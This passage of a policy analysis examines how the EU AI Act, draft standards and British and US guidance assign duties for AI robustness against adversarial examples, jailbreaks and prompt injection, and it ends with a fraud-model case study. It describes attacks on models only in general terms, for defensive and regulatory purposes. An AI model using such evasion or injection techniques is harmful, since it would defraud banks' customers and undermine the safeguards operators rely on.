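In Article 15 of the Act, "robustness" mainly means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a company may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. The Act puts adversarial examples, which machine learning researchers treat as a matter of robustness, under cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Companies must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several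 kinds of attack, including those that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The article therefore names the model as a target but applies its requirement to the system. A company could train its model to resist hostile inputs, but it could also watch for repeated queries, close an attacker's account or limit what a wrong answer can do. It could also cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that a robust model would cost more than the attacks it prevented. Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy. Companies must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require a figure for accuracy under attack, so a buyer may not learn how well the system handles hostile inputs.

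The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits adversarial examples poorly, because the people who send them are often ordinary users. Someone who words a loan application to fool a credit model has permission to apply for a loan. The drafters presumably meant to cover such applicants, since they named adversarial examples in the same paragraph, but a company could dispute that. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

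*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that a system can sometimes comply even if nobody knows how to make its model fully robust. The requirement applies to the system as a whole, and the model is only one component, so a company can reduce the risk with measures outside the model. The centre warned, however, that this might not be possible for some high-risk systems that use newer AI techniques. The report doesn't bind a court and was written while the Act was still a proposal, but the final version of Article 15 still places the duty on the system.

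The warning matters most when other software can't check the model's answer. A lender can protect a credit model by confirming an applicant's income with the employer. A system that identifies people from camera images alone has fewer such checks. If neither the model nor the safeguards around it can reduce the risk to an appropriate level, the company can't lawfully sell the system for that use.

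### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

Companies were due to start meeting the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

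Systems already in use before these dates are mostly exempt until their owners make significant changes to the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage improvements. A lender that starts using a fragile credit model in November 2027 can keep it without meeting Article 15. If the lender later switches to a more robust model and a regulator considers that a significant change, the whole system must comply.

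The standard meant to explain Article 15's cybersecurity duty, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released it for formal comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry, which forecasts publication in January 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers.

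Like Article 15, the draft groups its measures under prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks to test, on what the tester assumes the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. A company that can't reasonably use a technique may choose another measure if it documents its reasons. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it leaves conventional computer security to other standards, so following this draft alone would not secure a company's system.

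The draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". Many of the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected would not qualify, because the phishers had replaced or removed whole logos. The draft covers such attacks under "model evasion", which it defines without limiting the size of the change. But a company that read "adversarial testing" in the narrow sense could test thousands of tiny changes without trying the tricks that criminals use.

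The Omnibus also connects Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this applies only to the extent that the company's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements, so a company can't ignore attacks on its model.

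### Duties that reach the model

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It binds suppliers that offer these models in the EU, wherever the suppliers are based (scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Omnibus's later dates for high-risk systems don't apply to Article 55.

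The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires the supplier to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This most naturally means protecting the model from theft and tampering, which is different from making it resist hostile inputs. Other duties deal with the model's behaviour. The supplier must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* lists "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of models" among the necessary evaluations. These duties apply whether the supplier offers the model alone or inside a product.

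This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty on the model itself, but it requires no particular level of robustness. A supplier that finds a dangerous jailbreak could retrain the model or put a guard classifier in front of it. The duty also concerns large-scale harm, so a flaw that let fraudsters steal from one bank's customers, though serious for the bank, would not necessarily be a systemic risk.

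A new European Union prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, is more specific about attackers. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of people made without their consent. A company may not sell a system if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The EU's examples of safeguards include changes to the model, such as training it to refuse, as well as output filters and restrictions on use. The company must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round these safeguards.

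The prohibition contains something like a legal threat model. It evidently covers users who reword a forbidden request, but apparently not those who must retrain the model extensively to get what they want. The preamble adds that corrective measures should consider how the company released the system, including open-source releases. This matters because users who download a model can remove filters that run outside it.

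### British, European and American guidance

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the program runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes several defences, including training models to prioritise genuine instructions, but objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency said prompt injection might be much worse than SQL injection and harder to counter, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true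 nature of AI prompt injection*.

The NCSC prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker doesn't have. The owner should therefore limit what the model can do when someone fools it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

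This advice is about systems, and it goes further than Article 15 by ruling out language models for some owners. It fits an agent with access to money or private files, but it may be too pessimistic about designs such as CaMeL, which separate instructions from data outside the model. Those designs do prevent the agent from completing some tasks.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, divides security work by role in its specification TS 104 223 (April 2025), which sets out 13 principles as baseline requirements. According to Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025), the specification is for developers, vendors, integrators and operators, among others, so neither the company that trains a model nor the one that runs it can assume that security is entirely the other's job. The NCSC's suggestions on prompt injection follow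 the same specification. Earlier guidance, CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), addressed "providers of any systems that use artificial intelligence".

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives companies common names for attacks and describes defences and their limits, which helps a buyer and a supplier agree on what to test. It imposes no duties. NIST's later work focuses more on systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for products that use one agent and those that use several.

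### A flaw without a patch

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it to the company that makes it. The company writes a patch, and a public notice lists the versions customers should replace. Many notices include a CVE identifier, a number from a shared catalogue, so that everyone can identify the flaw the same way.

In March 2020 CERT/CC, the coordination centre that had published the notice on Cylance in 2019, published another about a flaw in almost every modern classifier. The flaw affects neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence the inputs to such a network can make it give wrong answers. In the cases the centre knew about, this took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

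In the note, the centre could not tell customers which version to install, and it knew of no specific practical solution. It notified no vendors because it was not describing any one product. The note's severity score is 0 only because all the fields used to calculate it are blank. The centre advised owners to train and test models on attacked inputs and to put ordinary layers of defence around the models. It called adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model that has to face hostile inputs, but added that such training guarantees nothing.

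A notice of this kind also treats vulnerability as a yes-or-no question, although model robustness is a matter of degree. Under the note's definition, a network that withstands attack on 75 per cent of test images and one that withstands attack on none are both vulnerable, so the notice would not help an owner choose between them.

Three of the note's four authors later helped write *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. An identifier is more useful for a flaw in one trained model than for a flaw in a whole method of training. For instance, it could have warned every company using the public version of Magika that attackers could use the same parameters to design files against their products. But if retraining stops one attack and leaves thousands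 of variants, people who find flaws could add many entries to the catalogue without making the model much safer.

Flaws outside the model fit the reporting process better. When Anthropic's coding agent allowed a network command without approval, the company could remove that command from its list of exceptions and announce which version had the fix. A reporting system built around patches will therefore tend to get the surrounding software fixed first, even when flaws in the model are more useful to attackers.

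### A bank that buys its fraud model

Suppose a European bank buys a model that scores payments for signs of fraud. The supplier trained the model on payments from many banks. The bank sets the score at which it holds a payment, adds its own rules, and employs people to review held payments.

| Weakness | Who can find it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a payment into odd amounts lowers its score | The supplier, by examining the model, or the bank, by sending test payments | The supplier by retraining, or the bank with a rule about linked payments |
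| The bank's threshold lets through too many small frauds | The bank | The bank |
| Fraudsters can make unlimited trial payments | The bank | The bank |
| Someone has tampered with the supplier's training data | Usually only the supplier | The supplier |
| Criminals start using a new method at this bank | The bank, from customers' complaints | The bank with a rule at once, or the supplier by retraining later |

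The bank can run only black-box tests because it doesn't have access to the parameters. The supplier can run white-box tests, but only on the model, because it doesn't know the bank's threshold, rules or staff response times. A test of the whole screen needs both companies. The bank also has to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model, because the new version may score the same payments differently and make the old threshold too strict or too lenient.

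Whether Article 15 of the AI Act applies to the bank depends on how the bank uses the scores. Under the Act's definitions, which the CEN-CENELEC draft repeats, the bank is a provider because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name, and a deployer because it uses the system. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 doesn't cover a screen that only holds suspicious payments. If the bank also used the scores to judge creditworthiness, the article would probably apply.

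In that case, the amended Article 25 would require the bank and its supplier to have a written agreement specifying the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" the bank needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A related rule applies when a buyer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate, which can include disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Neither rule helps a bank whose screen only detects fraud, so the bank has to negotiate access itself.

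If fraud gets past the screen, the customer will normally seek a refund from the bank. EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments that customers didn't authorise, and EU rules on financial firms' technology keep a bank responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology from a supplier. The bank can then try to recover its loss from the supplier, but how much it gets will depend largely on their contract. A promise of "appropriate security" would be hard to enforce, because every available model fails under some attacks. The supplier could instead promise that the model will catch 90 per cent of a specified set of frauds after specified changes, which the bank can test. Like robust accuracy, this promise needs a definition of the permitted changes.

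### Who should carry the duty

The case for putting legal duties on suppliers is that often nobody else can repair the model, and one repair can protect many buyers. Suppose retraining costs the supplier €2 million and saves each of 50 banks €100,000 in fraud. The banks together save €5 million, but no single bank would pay for the retraining, and the supplier gains nothing unless it can charge them. A legal duty could get the work done when the banks can't organise to buy it together. Many buyers also lack the skill to test a model. Most organisations in the 2020 survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues said they didn't have the tools to secure their models.

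A duty to reach a given robustness score would be much harder to justify. The supplier doesn't know what each buyer's attackers want or which changes they can make, so a regulator would have to choose one set of changes for everybody. Suppliers would then train their models to resist those changes, and the models could lose accuracy on legitimate inputs to stop attacks that some buyers never face. A certificate would have the same limitation, since it covers only the changes in its definition.

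The bank knows much more about its attackers. It sees which payments customers dispute, can delay a transfer while it calls the account holder, and can introduce a new rule the same afternoon. Putting the duty on the bank also gives it a reason to use these powers, since it can no longer blame the model for every loss. But the bank can fulfill this duty properly only if it knows how the model fails. Otherwise it may rely on the model to catch the frauds the model is worst at detecting.

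Each company's duties should therefore match what it can do. The supplier should report how the model performs against stated attacks, give buyers enough access to run their own attacks, and repair serious flaws. The bank should test the whole screen against the frauds it expects and limit the damage when the model is wrong. Article 25 partly divides duties this way for high-risk systems. For a screen that only detects fraud, a large bank may get the same terms by threatening to buy elsewhere, while a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier discloses.
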